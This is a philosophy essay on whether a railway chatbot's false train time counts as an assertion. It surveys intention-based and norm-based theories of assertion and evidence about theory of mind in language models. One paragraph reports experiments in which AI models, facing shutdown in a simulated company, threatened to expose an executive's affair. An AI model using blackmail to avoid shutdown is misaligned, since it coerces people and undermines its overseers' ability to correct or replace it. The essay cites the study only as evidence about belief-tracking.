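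Tiehen illustrates Pearl's reasoning with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month (P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)). The economists who studied the records do not think that prayer brought the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and the weather conditions in a drought also tended to bring rain later. Whether praying works depends on P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain if someone had the church pray regardless of the weather. The records fit both "prayer → rain" and "prayer ← drought → rain", and more records of the same kind would not settle which is right. A learner needs some causal assumptions to start with. Pearl holds that standard deep learning systems have none, and so can never learn what causes what.

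The mathematics is sound, but it concerns data such as dates of prayers and rainfall. A language model's training text contains such data along with the economists' explanation of it, and many reports by people who changed something and saw what happened. Tiehen quotes the slogan "No causes in, no causes out", but people often write about causes. He could answer that a system with no concept of cause would find only more word patterns in those reports. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Pearl's result. The premise also fits a base model better than a chatbot, which is trained further on ratings of its own replies and so learns partly from the effects of its own interventions.

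Evidence on how models track beliefs also counts against part of Tiehen's case. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires distinguishing her false belief from the facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written tasks of this kind as six-year-olds do. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to such tasks often made the older GPT-3.5 fail. For example, when a character found a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the model attributed a false belief to her even if the bag was transparent. Models have since improved, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the leading ones as matching people on many such tests.

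Tiehen explains how a model can score highly without inferring any hidden state. Other people's beliefs are hidden, but the word "believes" is on the page, so a model can learn how such words go together. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of heads tracked whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world. A later group retrieved the word needed for the answer, and the two groups together determined the output.

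Sahin and colleagues found that the mechanism was largely general. Their comparisons included false photographs, which show a scene that has since changed, and tasks with no natural language. This counts against Tiehen's explanation, because a mechanism that works without mental words can't consist in knowing how those words go together. But it supports his broader suspicion that a model can pass the test without a theory specifically of minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have such a theory.

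Tiehen proposes testing instead whether models use what they know about minds. He argues that a system with a theory of mind should exploit it constantly, and says that regular lying or threats of blackmail would impress him far more than test scores. He found little evidence of either. Yet in experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers were given control of a simulated company's email. They learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down, and in many runs they threatened to expose him. The experimenters had left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and their training data no doubt included many stories about blackmail. But a threat works only through what its victim believes and fears, so by Tiehen's own standard these results are strong evidence against his skepticism.

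This evidence undermines Tiehen's claim that models *cannot* have intentions about beliefs, but it doesn't show that the railway's chatbot was trying to influence the passenger's beliefs. A model may be able to keep track of what Sally thinks without using that ability when someone asks about trains.

### How much ordinary talk requires

The intention view may require too much of people as well. In *Speech Acts: The Contemporary Theoretical Landscape*, Harris, Fogal and Moss describe a long-standing objection based on three-year-olds, who talk but routinely fail explicit false-belief tests. If claiming something requires intentions about other people's beliefs, a three-year-old who says that the dog has gone out may not be claiming anything. Defenders of the intention view reply that newer experiments, which don't involve questioning children, suggest that even infants notice others' goals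 and false beliefs. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on indirect evidence that children have the ability, so defenders can't demand much stronger evidence for machines.

Adults rarely plan their remarks either. Grice said that he did not mean to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought we presume that speakers intend what their words normally convey, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. He was explaining how we tell *which* intention a person has, and he took for granted that people have intentions. His account therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has one, though it may seem unfair to deny it one if the clerk's intention comes to little more than what we presume.

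Several philosophers have proposed weaker requirements. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest that a speaker needs only an objective, which may not require consciousness. Tiehen accepts this change, because his complaint is about what the objective would have to concern. He has more difficulty with Bernard Williams's view that a sincere assertion is simply the direct expression of a belief, with no thought about the hearer's mind. Tiehen concedes that on a view like this models might make assertions, or at least the "proto-assertions" that Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne describe, even without a theory of mind.

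The chatbot would then need only something like a belief that the last train leaves at 23:10. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a relevant 2024 study of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity while the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could recover what the main character believed and, separately, what was true in the story. The classifiers also worked on other tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that these internal states affect what the models do. The states became more reliable with larger models and with training to follow instructions.

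Such states can resemble beliefs more or less closely. Suppose the chatbot says 23:10, and the passenger then asks whether she can stay at dinner until 22:50. If it says yes, works out when she should leave the restaurant and gives the same time when she rephrases her question, it has something that functions much like a belief. The resemblance is much weaker if its answer changes with the wording. Goals can vary in the same way. Under a definition that requires an intention, an output either is an assertion or isn't, so anyone who applies the definition to chatbots has to decide how closely a goal must resemble an intention to count as one.

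### A sentence with its usual meaning

Even if the sceptics are right that the chatbot intends nothing, the passenger still read an English sentence. Green defends this modest conclusion in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, using Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it performs a phatic act, and other people can still judge whether the sentence is true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same sentence would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the shape.

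Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar and parts of speech, and that words uttered in a phatic act keep their usual meaning. He uses this against Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots" and inferred that their output has no meaning because they have no intention to communicate. That inference is a mistake, since a sentence can mean something even if the person who utters it means nothing by it. Green takes no position on whether models understand their words or assert anything with them.

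His argument is convincing, and it explains how the passenger could be misled even if nobody made a claim. The sentence "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10" had a definite meaning and was false.

### What practice could change

If the intention view is right, people cannot turn a machine's outputs into claims by agreeing to treat them as claims. A law could make the company pay for the passenger's hotel, just as it could for a misleading sign. Regulators could require chatbots to give only times that match the timetable, and to correct any that don't. Passengers might complain that the chatbot had "told" them something, and everybody might understand them. These practices might regulate a machine's sentences very well, but the sentences still would not be claims without the right kind of intention.

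Strawson's account also allows a society to create a new procedure, such as "posting an official time", in which a sentence on a train company's website binds the company regardless of what anyone intended. A chatbot could take part in this procedure, just as a bridge-playing program can redouble. But posting an official time would be a different act from telling a passenger when her train leaves.

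By Grice's definition, the company didn't claim that the last train leaves at 23:10. The chatbot did only if it was openly trying to make the passenger believe this, and nothing in the exchange shows that it was. If expressing a belief-like state is enough to make a claim, the chatbot may have made one, or something close to one.

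## Norms that define the act of asserting

Strawson contrasted telling someone something with redoubling, which only the rules of bridge make possible. In 1996 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that the two are more alike than Strawson thought. On his account, an utterance is a claim because a particular norm applies to it, much as moving a king and a rook together is castling because the rules of chess apply to the move. The speaker doesn't have to intend to change the hearer's beliefs. The chatbot's reply about the 23:10 could therefore be a claim if the norm applies to the chatbot, even if nothing in the program was trying to convince the passenger.

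### Rules that people can and can't break

John Searle, an American philosopher who developed Austin's work, distinguished regulative rules, which govern an existing activity, from constitutive rules, which create a new one. Table manners are regulative because people would eat without them, whereas the rules of chess are constitutive because nobody could give checkmate without them. Searle thought that constitutive rules typically take the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for example, attacking the king so that it has no escape counts as checkmate.

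Nobody can break a rule of the form "X counts as Y". A player who announces checkmate when the king can still escape has failed to give checkmate, rather than given it illegally. If the rule for assertion were "Saying what one knows counts as asserting it", a ticket clerk who misread the timetable and told a passenger the wrong time would have asserted nothing, and neither would anyone who lied.

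Williamson avoids this result by using "constitutive" differently. In his sense, a constitutive rule necessarily governs every performance of an act, but people can break it while still performing the act. In chess, for example, a player who castles while in check breaks a rule, but if neither player notices, they are still playing chess. Likewise, the clerk who says 23:10 has broken the rule of assertion but has still made an assertion.

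Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, points out that writers on the subject often run two statements together:

- The rule: one must assert something only if it has a certain property, such as being true.
- The definition: to assert something is to say it while being subject to that rule.

Nobody can break the definition of asserting, which works like Searle's rule about checkmate, but the definition contains an ordinary prohibition that people break every day.

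### Williamson's hypothesis

Williamson hypothesizes that assertion has exactly one constitutive rule, of the form "One must: assert p only if p has C", where p is the content and C is a property that a theory of assertion has to identify. The "must" covers everything after the colon, so the rule forbids asserting p when p lacks C but never obliges anyone to assert anything. Williamson adds that no other act has this as its only constitutive rule, so the rule can define assertion.

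An utterance is an assertion because the speaker is subject to the rule, whether or not the speaker obeys it, just as a motorist doing fifty in a thirty zone is still subject to the speed limit. Other considerations can outweigh the rule. Someone who lies to save a life breaks it but may be right to do so, and betraying a secret can be wrong even when it complies with the rule.

Williamson argues that a rule that defines assertion is not a convention, because it has no alternative. In his view, people who spoke under a different rule would be performing a different act. So artificial agents that developed their own signals would be making assertions only if the same rule governed those signals.

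### Four norms and four test cases

Philosophers who accept the general form disagree about C. These are the main proposals:

- The knowledge norm, which Williamson favours: one must assert p only if one knows p.
- The truth norm, which Matthew Weiner and Daniel Whiting defend: one must assert p only if p is true.
- The reasonable-belief norm, which Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend: one must assert p only if it is reasonable for one to believe p. (One need not actually believe it.)
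- The audience norm, which Manuel García-Carpintero defends: one must assert p only if doing so puts one's audience in a position to know p.

Others have proposed a weaker norm that requires only belief, or a stronger one that requires certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the examples that philosophers use to decide between them.

"It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although it is true of anyone indoors who hasn't noticed the rain. The knowledge norm explains the absurdity. Write p for "it is raining" and Kp for "the speaker knows that it is raining". To comply with the norm, the speaker would have to know that the sentence is true, K(p and not-Kp). Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so Kp and K(not-Kp) would both hold. Nobody can know a falsehood, so K(not-Kp) implies not-Kp. The speaker would both know and not know that it is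 raining, which is impossible, so nobody can assert the sentence and comply with the norm. The truth norm permits the remark whenever it is true, and its defenders have to explain the oddity differently, for example by general principles of cooperative conversation.

The lottery example also favours the knowledge norm. A fair lottery has a million tickets, and the draw has taken place, but nobody has seen the result. A friend tells a ticket-holder, "Your ticket didn't win." The chance of error is one in a million, yet the remark seems improper, and it would still seem improper with more tickets. Williamson argues that this is because the friend doesn't know that the ticket lost. Some philosophers reply that the friend also breaks the reasonable-belief norm, because odds alone don't make outright belief reasonable. Others deny that such remarks are always improper.

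Unlucky falsehoods count against the knowledge, truth and audience norms. Suppose a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Most people would say that he was right to answer as he did, but all three norms forbid his answer because it was false. The truth norm would even permit him to say that he has no cat, although he would be lying. Keith DeRose replies that people can break a rule blamelessly. On his view, the man's answer breaks the rule but is proper in a secondary sense, because he had good reason to think that he was complying. Critics ask why the norm shouldn't simply require good reason. They also complain that distinguishing two kinds of propriety lets a theorist explain away almost any judgement that conflicts with the theory.

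Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, and asserting it violates the knowledge norm. Yet she seems to be doing what a teacher should. The reasonable-belief norm permits her statement because her evidence would make it reasonable for her to believe it.

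| Norm | "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" | "Your ticket didn't win" | The stolen cat | Stella's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Truth | permits if true | permits if true | forbids | permits |
| Reasonable belief | usually forbids | disputed | permits | permits |
| Audience | usually forbids | forbids | forbids | permits if the pupils can learn from her |
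| Common judgement | improper | improper | proper | proper |

The reasonable-belief norm fits these judgements best, and experiments on people increasingly support it. In 2013 John Turri described a woman named Maria whose inventory wrongly listed a 1990 Rolex among her watches. He asked people whether she *should* tell a guest that she had one, and most said no, which suggested that assertions have to be true. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong. When they removed that detail and asked whether her statement was permissible, most people said it was. Markus Kneer also found that people accept well-supported statements that turn out false, but not statements based on a hunch. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann then showed that many of Turri's participants had taken "should" to mean "would it serve her purposes?". When they ruled out that reading,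 most people's answers to Turri's own stories no longer implied that assertions have to be true.

These experiments show what people permit, but neither they nor the examples about rain and lotteries establish that a norm *defines* asserting. Perhaps speakers present themselves as knowing what they say, and it is wrong to mislead people. That would explain what is wrong with the lottery remark without any norm special to assertion. The question "How do you know?" is also weak evidence for a knowledge norm, because people also ask "Are you sure?", which by the same reasoning would support a certainty norm.

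### What each norm requires of a speaker

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest asking, for each proposed norm, whether a machine-learning system could follow it. Their running example is an imaginary program that gives a loan applicant a credit score, and they ask what it would take for the program to commit itself to the claim that the applicant is a high risk. They expect to find that existing theories are modelled too closely on humans, and that adapting them to machines will improve them for people too. They leave the project to others. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category, and Dever is sympathetic to the view that simply representing something as true commits one to it.

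Following a norm takes more than complying with it or being subject to it. A station clock that shows the right time complies with the truth norm without following it, and a new employee who has never read the dress code is still subject to it. Williamson's definition requires only that the speaker be subject to the norm, so a machine could fail Cappelen and Dever's test and still make assertions. The test is still relevant because Williamson thinks that taking part in a practice presumably requires some sensitivity to the difference between keeping its rules and breaking them.

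The truth norm requires the least, only an output that can be false, and the chatbot's reply was false. But a departure board that shows the wrong platform also produces a false output, and nobody thinks the board did something it must not do. People blame whoever runs it. A supporter of the truth norm can ignore what the chatbot believes, but still has to explain why the "must" applies to the chatbot if it doesn't apply to the board.

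It seems natural to apply the knowledge norm only to speakers that could know things. A system incapable of knowledge could still be subject to the norm, but it would break it with every assertion and could comply only by keeping silent. The norm couldn't be used to tell that system's good assertions from its bad ones. Whether a chatbot can know when a train leaves depends on what knowledge is. If knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, a chatbot with something like beliefs and a live timetable feed might know the departure time. A chatbot that gives 23:10 only because such times are common in its training text is more like the friend in the lottery example, though probably much less likely to be right.

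Cappelen and Dever also list norms on which speakers must believe, or rationally believe, that they know what they assert. Unlike the knowledge norm, these allow for honest error, but they require more of the speaker's mind, because the speaker must have beliefs about its own knowledge. If Tiehen is right about language models, they lack the concept of belief that they would need to form such beliefs.

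Under the reasonable-belief norm, one answer to what makes a chatbot's belief reasonable is its evidence. The reply would have had good support if the railway company had connected the chatbot to an official timetable that wrongly listed a 23:10, but none if the chatbot made the time up. Mikkel Gerken also requires speakers to be able to articulate their reasons. Chatbots do this just as fluently for an invented time, so an articulate answer is poor evidence that the reasons it mentions played any part in producing it.

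The audience norm is about whether an assertion puts the hearer in a position to know something. A passenger can learn the time of a train from a reliable chatbot whatever is going on inside it. Cappelen and Dever find the knowledge norm tempting for machines because they think people should interpret machines in whatever way gives the interpreters the most knowledge. That reason seems to fit the audience norm better, since the knowledge is the hearer's. But a thermometer can also put people in a position to know the temperature, so meeting this condition doesn't distinguish telling people things from showing them.

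### Stella and the chatbot

Stella, the teacher in Lackey's example, is an attractive model for a machine. If she can properly assert what she doesn't believe, then asserting doesn't seem to require belief, and a chatbot may not need beliefs to assert either.

The example supports less than this. Stella lacks one belief, about human origins, but has many others that explain her behaviour. She believes that the evidence favours evolution, that her pupils should learn what the evidence supports, and that the sentence she has chosen will teach them that. Without those beliefs she would only be reciting a sentence about *Homo erectus*, and she would no longer look like a conscientious teacher. Her grasp of the evidence is also what would make it reasonable for her to believe what she says. A statement from a system with no beliefs can be true and useful to pupils, but it lacks everything else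 that makes Stella's statement a good one.

Stella is a better model for a chatbot that has some belief-like states. Suppose the timetable data lists 22:40, but the chatbot's internal states favour 23:10 because of something in its training, and it has learned to give the listed time. If it answers 22:40, it reports what the evidence supports despite its own inclination, as Stella does. Her example shows that such a reply need not be insincere in any way that makes it improper, but it can't show that the reply is an assertion, because Lackey assumes that teachers make assertions and asks only which ones are proper.

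### Whether asserting is like playing a game

*Assertion, Norms, and Games* (Maitra 2009) rejects the analogy with games that Williamson's account relies on. In baseball, a batter is out after three strikes. If the umpire miscounts and nobody notices, a batter may get a fourth strike and the game goes on. But a batter who admits that he has had three strikes and refuses to leave has stopped playing baseball. Maitra concludes that a player can't break a constitutive rule *flagrantly*, meaning deliberately and conspicuously, and still be playing.

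But people can flagrantly break the truth and knowledge norms and still make assertions. The baseball star Pete Rose denied for years that he was a chronic gambler. Most fans thought this was false, and he later admitted he had lied. Maitra argues that his denial must have been an assertion, or the fans would have had little to be angry about. So neither norm is constitutive in the way the three-strikes rule is. She also notes that the three-strikes rule defines an out, whereas the knowledge norm presupposes the act of asserting and restricts it.

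Maitra finds a similar contrast with the authority to command. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without authority. But a student who tells a teacher that there will be no final exam hasn't given an order, since everyone can see that the student lacks the authority. Rose, by contrast, made an assertion even though his audience could see that he didn't know it to be true.

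Maitra observes that games also have a point, which lets people judge a move apart from what the player wants. A father's pitches can be "too good" for his small child. Nobody complains that an assertion was too good in this way, and people use language for so many purposes that it is hard to find one that corresponds to winning.

García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, replies that the critics are wrong about games. Gaylord Perry, a pitcher in the baseball Hall of Fame, is widely thought to have thrown illegal pitches throughout his career. If obeying the rules were a condition of playing, neither he nor his teammates were playing baseball in those games. Chess is no stricter. Under one American rulebook, an illegal move stands if the players discover it more than ten moves later, and the game continues. Even the international rules on checkmate refer to *legal*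 moves. (This takes care of a spoilsport whom the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined, who denies that his king is immobilised and waves it about in the air to prove it.)

García-Carpintero also gives little weight to the "counts as" test, since anyone can rewrite a prohibition as part of a definition. For example, "Don't castle while in check" becomes "Castling is, among other things, a move that one may not make while in check". The definition of assertion has the same structure, since it contains a "must".

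He still has to explain why the batter who refuses to leave has stopped playing, while Perry had not. He answers that players must intend to be answerable to the rules, and that a rational person can't intend this while acting in a way that does nothing to make it more likely. A cheat wants his moves to count under the rules and hopes that nobody catches him, whereas the batter has given up on the rules. By this test Rose was cheating rather than refusing to play, because his denial could help him only if people took it as something that ought to be true. I think this disposes of Maitra's best example, but it also brings an intention back into the account. Williamson's definition seemed to spare us from looking for an intention in the chatbot, but now the chatbot may need to intend to be answerable.

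Marsili objects to the word "constitutive" itself. In football, a player who takes a free kick must not touch the ball again until someone else has. Football without that rule would still be football in the ordinary sense, but by Williamson's strict standard it would be a slightly different game, so the rule is constitutive. By that standard, every rule of every practice is constitutive, including García-Carpintero's example of a merely regulative rule, that chess players must press the clock with the hand that moved the piece. García-Carpintero can rightly say that some rules matter more than others to what is distinctive about a game, but this difference of degree doesn't establish Williamson's special class of rules.

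Marsili concludes that calling the norm constitutive means only that it governs assertions directly, not through a wider norm such as politeness. If so, there is no particular reason to expect just one such norm, or to expect it to apply only to assertions. Swearing and admitting that something is so seem to be subject to the same norm as asserting it. Being subject to the norm would then be necessary for asserting but not sufficient, so showing that a norm of truth binds the chatbot would not be enough to show that its replies are assertions.

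### Whether a norm explains the act

A person who utters "Bill will close the window" may be asserting that Bill will close it, asking him to do it or practising English pronunciation. In *What Is Assertion*, MacFarlane (2011) asks what makes the utterance one of these acts rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, he and Maitra both object that defining assertion by a norm doesn't answer this question, because the definition identifies an obligation that speakers incur by asserting but not what they do to incur it.

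In castling, the king moves two squares and the rook jumps over it, so the move has a physical description besides the restriction about check. The only descriptive part of the definition of assertion is that the speaker says something, and an actor does that too. Whether someone is asserting therefore depends on whether they are subject to the norm. It would be circular to give the obvious explanation, that the clerk is subject to the norm and the actor isn't because only the clerk is making an assertion.

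García-Carpintero has a partial reply. He distinguishes rules that describe a possible practice from rules that are in force, and holds that some further fact, such as collective acceptance, puts a rule in force. If that fact doesn't depend on who is asserting what, the definition isn't circular. But until someone identifies the fact, a person who is unsure whether the chatbot made an assertion will be just as unsure whether the norm applied to it.

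Peter Pagin sees another difference from games. Chess players who disagree about a rule can look it up, whereas philosophers have argued about the norm of assertion since 1996 by appealing to intuitions about lotteries and stolen cats. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp answer that philosophers disagree about the general principle but mostly agree about particular cases. However, philosophers also disagree about what the rule is when they dispute whether the assertion in the stolen cat case breaks it excusably or doesn't break it at all.

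Cappelen (2011), in *Against Assertion*, thinks that the search for a norm that defines assertion has failed because there is no such norm. People say things, and different norms apply to what they say in different settings. A cook's dim memory of making a curry for a vegan dinner may be good enough grounds for saying "There is no cheese in this curry" to a guest who dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy to lactose. In Cappelen's view, a theory of language needs only sayings and their changing norms, commitments, causes and effects, and "assertion" is largely an invention of philosophers.

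This conclusion doesn't follow from the curry example. A single norm could require *enough* evidence, with the amount depending on what is at stake, just as a single law against dangerous driving requires different speeds in fog and in sunshine. Turri offers another explanation, which is that speakers make a conjecture in one setting, an assertion in another and a guarantee in a third. But Cappelen's proposal has a practical attraction in the case of machines. The passenger could set aside whether the chatbot *asserted* anything and still ask what it said, which standards apply to train times on a railway company's website, and who has to meet them.

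If Williamson's definition is right, the chatbot claimed that the last train leaves at 23:10 only if a norm of assertion applied to it when it said so. If one did, the mistaken reply broke the knowledge, truth and audience norms, but that is no reason to deny that the chatbot made a claim. Whether the reply also broke the reasonable-belief norm depends on what timetable the chatbot had.

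## What puts a norm of assertion in force

Defining assertion by a norm leaves open whether the norm binds anyone, just as the written rules of a new card game bind nobody until people play it. The chatbot's reply about the 23:10 can break the norm only if something has put the norm in force for chatbots too. Williamson argues that convention can't put the norm of assertion in force, though it seems the obvious answer because it puts the rules of most games in force.

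### The argument from necessity

Williamson's argument, in *Knowing and Asserting*, concerns necessity, where something is necessary if it holds in every possible world (every way things could have been) and contingent if it holds only in some:

1. Constitutive norms define assertion.
2. A constitutive norm necessarily governs every performance of the act it defines, so it imposes its obligation in every possible world.
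3. Conventions are arbitrary. People could have had different ones, so a convention imposes its obligation only in some possible worlds.
4. Therefore assertion is not conventional.

Searle drew a similar contrast within chess. It is a rule that checkmate wins, but only a convention that the king is larger than a pawn.

If this argument worked, it would also show that redoubling at bridge and marrying a couple aren't conventional, since constitutive rules define those acts too. Yet even Strawson accepted that these acts are conventional. Games are a further problem for the argument, because Williamson models assertion on them and they are about as conventional as anything people do.

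García-Carpintero finds the mistake using John Rawls's 1955 distinction between the blueprint for a practice and a practice that people engage in. A blueprint is an abstract object that, like a number, exists in every possible world, and it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A rule gives people reasons when it is in force, and it is in force only where something has made it so.

His example is football at an English public school in 1800, before anyone had written down the rules. Two historians propose codes for it, which he calls 1800F1 and 1800F2. To fill in the example, suppose that the first code lets players catch the ball, the second forbids it, and the first correctly describes how the boys played. Both codes define possible games, and anyone who played either game would have to obey its rules. But nobody has ever played 1800F2, so its ban on catching has never bound anyone. The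 boys could have agreed to play 1800F2 instead and would presumably have enjoyed it as much. The rules of 1800F1 were therefore in force at the school by convention, even though they define 1800F1 in every possible world.

The argument runs together two statements that are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, if people play 1800F1, its rules bind them.
- If people play 1800F1, its rules necessarily bind them.

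Only the top statement follows from the fact that the rules define the game. That statement can be true even if the boys play 1800F1 by convention and its rules therefore bind them by convention. Likewise, if the knowledge norm defines assertion, nobody can assert anything without being subject to that norm, but a convention could still explain why people have a practice with that norm and not another.

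Williamson comes close to granting this. He allows that a population may by convention use some device to perform one speech act, and later by convention use it to perform another with slightly different rules. Convention could then determine which act English speakers perform with a declarative sentence, even if it does not determine which rule defines each act.

### Whether another norm would have served as well

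García-Carpintero shows that assertion could be conventional but denies that it is. He thinks the norm's purpose is ultimately to let people gain knowledge from what others tell them. In his view, such a norm is hardly arbitrary, because it is hard to see what else could have served that purpose equally well. He expects this purpose, together with social norms, to explain what puts the norm in force, though he does not work out the explanation.

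His reason works well against the idea that people might have managed with no norm of truthfulness, or with a norm of lying, but it is weaker against closer alternatives. One community might require speakers to know what they assert, and another might require only good evidence. Hearers in both would learn a great deal. If the two norms served them equally well, it would be arbitrary which one a community had, just as it is arbitrary that the British drive on the left, though not that they all drive on the same side. García-Carpintero imagines that a truth norm might once have defined the act that people perform with declarative sentences, and that a knowledge norm might define it now.

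García-Carpintero could answer that the alternative norms would not serve equally well. A strict norm makes people say less but lets hearers rely more on what they do say, and a community in which mistakes do serious harm may need the stricter one. Norms could then differ from place to place without being arbitrary. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, thinks that norms about how good a speaker's grounds must be may turn out to be universal, but that this is an empirical question. García-Carpintero's reason supports the claim that people need *some* norm linking claims to truth, but leaves open whether they have their particular norm partly by convention.

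### Pagin's challenge

Pagin doubts that anything puts a norm of assertion in force. Castling is possible only if some decision has put the rules of chess in force for the player. A person tidying a shelf may slide a king and a rook past each other without castling. Assertion does not seem to depend on any comparable decision. People appear to recognise first that someone has made a claim, and then to ask whether the speaker had good enough grounds.

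Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider three accounts of what puts a norm of assertion in force, and find a difficulty with each. The first is that speakers collectively accept the norm. Their acceptance would have to be tacit, and since theorists disagree so widely about the norm, speakers evidently can't tell by introspection what they have accepted. The second is that the norm governs assertion whatever anyone thinks. That would make sense of the philosophical debate as an investigation into what the norm is, but a norm that nobody can agree about probably has little influence on how people talk. The third is that each speaker has a private norm. Hearers would then apply their own norms to other people's remarks and systematically misinterpret them, which doesn't seem to happen.

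Pagin (2016), in *Problems with Norms of Assertion*, argues that disagreement about the norm of assertion undermines any account on which people understand assertion by grasping its norm. If speakers know what they are doing because they know which norm governs it, and they are all doing the same thing, they ought to agree about the norm.

Simion and Kelp reply that philosophers agree about particular cases, but this agreement doesn't save such an account. As Pagin and Marsili point out, philosophers still dispute what those cases show. Those who agree that the man with the stolen cat answered reasonably still disagree about whether he broke the norm, and people who had grasped the norm should be able to tell.

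Ordinary speakers disagree about this too. When Marsili and Wiegmann reran Turri's story about Maria and her faulty inventory, 180 of 202 people said that she should not tell her guest she had the watch. Half of these people then chose between two explanations. Graham reports that 64% chose the one that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth but break no rule, and 35% chose the one that she would also break a rule. This helps Pagin, because people who gave the same answer about a simple case disagreed about whether a rule was involved.

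A defender of the norm can compare it to grammar. English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", though few could state the rule and linguists dispute how to formulate it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks that mastering assertion involves grasping its norm implicitly, so he need not expect speakers to be able to state it. This explains how speakers could share a norm while disagreeing about the general principle. But the grammatical rule is credible because nearly everyone hears "red big bus" as wrong, and there is no such consensus that asserting a well-supported falsehood is wrong.

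People agree far more about liars, and about speakers who present a hunch as fact, than about honest mistakes. The evidence fits a norm that is definite about the first two cases and vague about mistakes. Vague norms can be in force, as "drive carefully" is. If the norm of assertion is vague in this way, Pagin's challenge counts against Williamson's hypothesis that a single exact condition defines assertion, but not against the more modest view that speakers are under some norm when they make claims.

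Greenberg argues in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* that asserting is an action, so norms on action can explain why some assertions are wrong. A clerk who makes up a departure time does wrong in much the same way as one who knowingly hands out last year's timetable. On this view, nobody has to put a special norm of assertion in force. But norms can then no longer define assertion, and the question about chatbots becomes whether norms on action bind them.

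### What keeps people telling the truth

*The Function of Assertion and Social Norms* (Graham 2019) takes a different approach, using an account of functions to explain why people keep making and believing assertions. An effect of a thing is its proper function within a system if the effect benefits the system and the thing persists there because of that benefit. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts, so thumping is not their function.

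To find the function of assertion, Graham starts from Martians imagined by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. Whenever these Martians seem to report something their hearers can't see for themselves, the report is false. Any Martian who checks will find this out and stop relying on reports. People make reports mainly to be believed, so once nobody believes the Martians' reports, they have no reason to keep making them. Coady concluded that any practice of reporting must be largely reliable. Graham points out that the argument shows only that some reports must be true, not that most are. It does show that speakers and hearers both need an incentive to take part, and Graham agrees with Millikan that hearers have one only if they learn the truth often enough. He concludes that the function of assertion is to produce true beliefs in hearers.

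That leaves the problem of why speakers don't cheat, which also arises for animal signals. Honeybees in one hive are close relatives, so a bee that dances to show where food is gains nothing by misleading the others. But a predator can get a meal by imitating the mating signal of its prey. If such deception became common enough, the prey would stop responding to the signal, and the signal would disappear or change its function.

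Graham describes several things that keep human speakers honest. Speakers' interests often coincide with those of their hearers. For example, someone who wants a lift from the airport has no reason to lie about when the plane lands. Hearers also check what they are told, and liars lose credibility and therefore influence. Finally, people have a social norm of telling the truth. In Graham's account, a social norm consists of a principle, a group's attitudes in support of it, and penalties that help make people comply, including other people's disapproval and the speaker's own guilt or shame.

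A penalty can change what it is rational to say. Suppose two taxi drivers can tell each other where to find passengers. Each earns 2 without help, gains another 2 from a true tip, and loses 1 by giving one away. If both are honest, each gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. But a driver who lies to an honest colleague gets 4, and a driver who lies to a liar gets 2, where honesty would have brought only 1. Each driver does better by lying, whatever the other does, so both lie and both get 2. Now suppose that guilt and other drivers' contempt reduce a liar's payoff by 2. Lying then brings 2 against an honest colleague and 0 against a liar, while honesty still brings 3 and 1, so each driver does better by being honest. Graham argues that a norm can make honesty rational in this way without any authority to enforce it, provided that people care about it enough.

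Kelp's *Assertion: A Function First Account* gives assertion a more ambitious function, generating *knowledge* in hearers. Kelp thinks a knowledge rule for speakers makes sense because it helps assertion fulfil this function reliably. Kelp and Simion later developed the view in their book *Sharing Knowledge*. As Greco (2023) explains in a review, the view implies that an assertion is epistemically good if it is disposed to generate knowledge in hearers.

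A function can explain why a community would want a norm of assertion, but it doesn't oblige anyone to follow one. A heart that stops pumping is defective, but it hasn't violated an obligation. *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* therefore distinguishes the norms that come with natural functions, such as the function of perception, from social norms. Assertion may work well when it informs people, but they are obliged not to assert something only if they hold one another to a norm against it. Graham adds that people don't enforce constitutive norms as such, so any norm they do enforce must be at least a social norm. The constitutive norms of a practice can also differ from the norms people enforce. Basketball, for example, is officially a non-contact game, but referees allow a good deal of contact.

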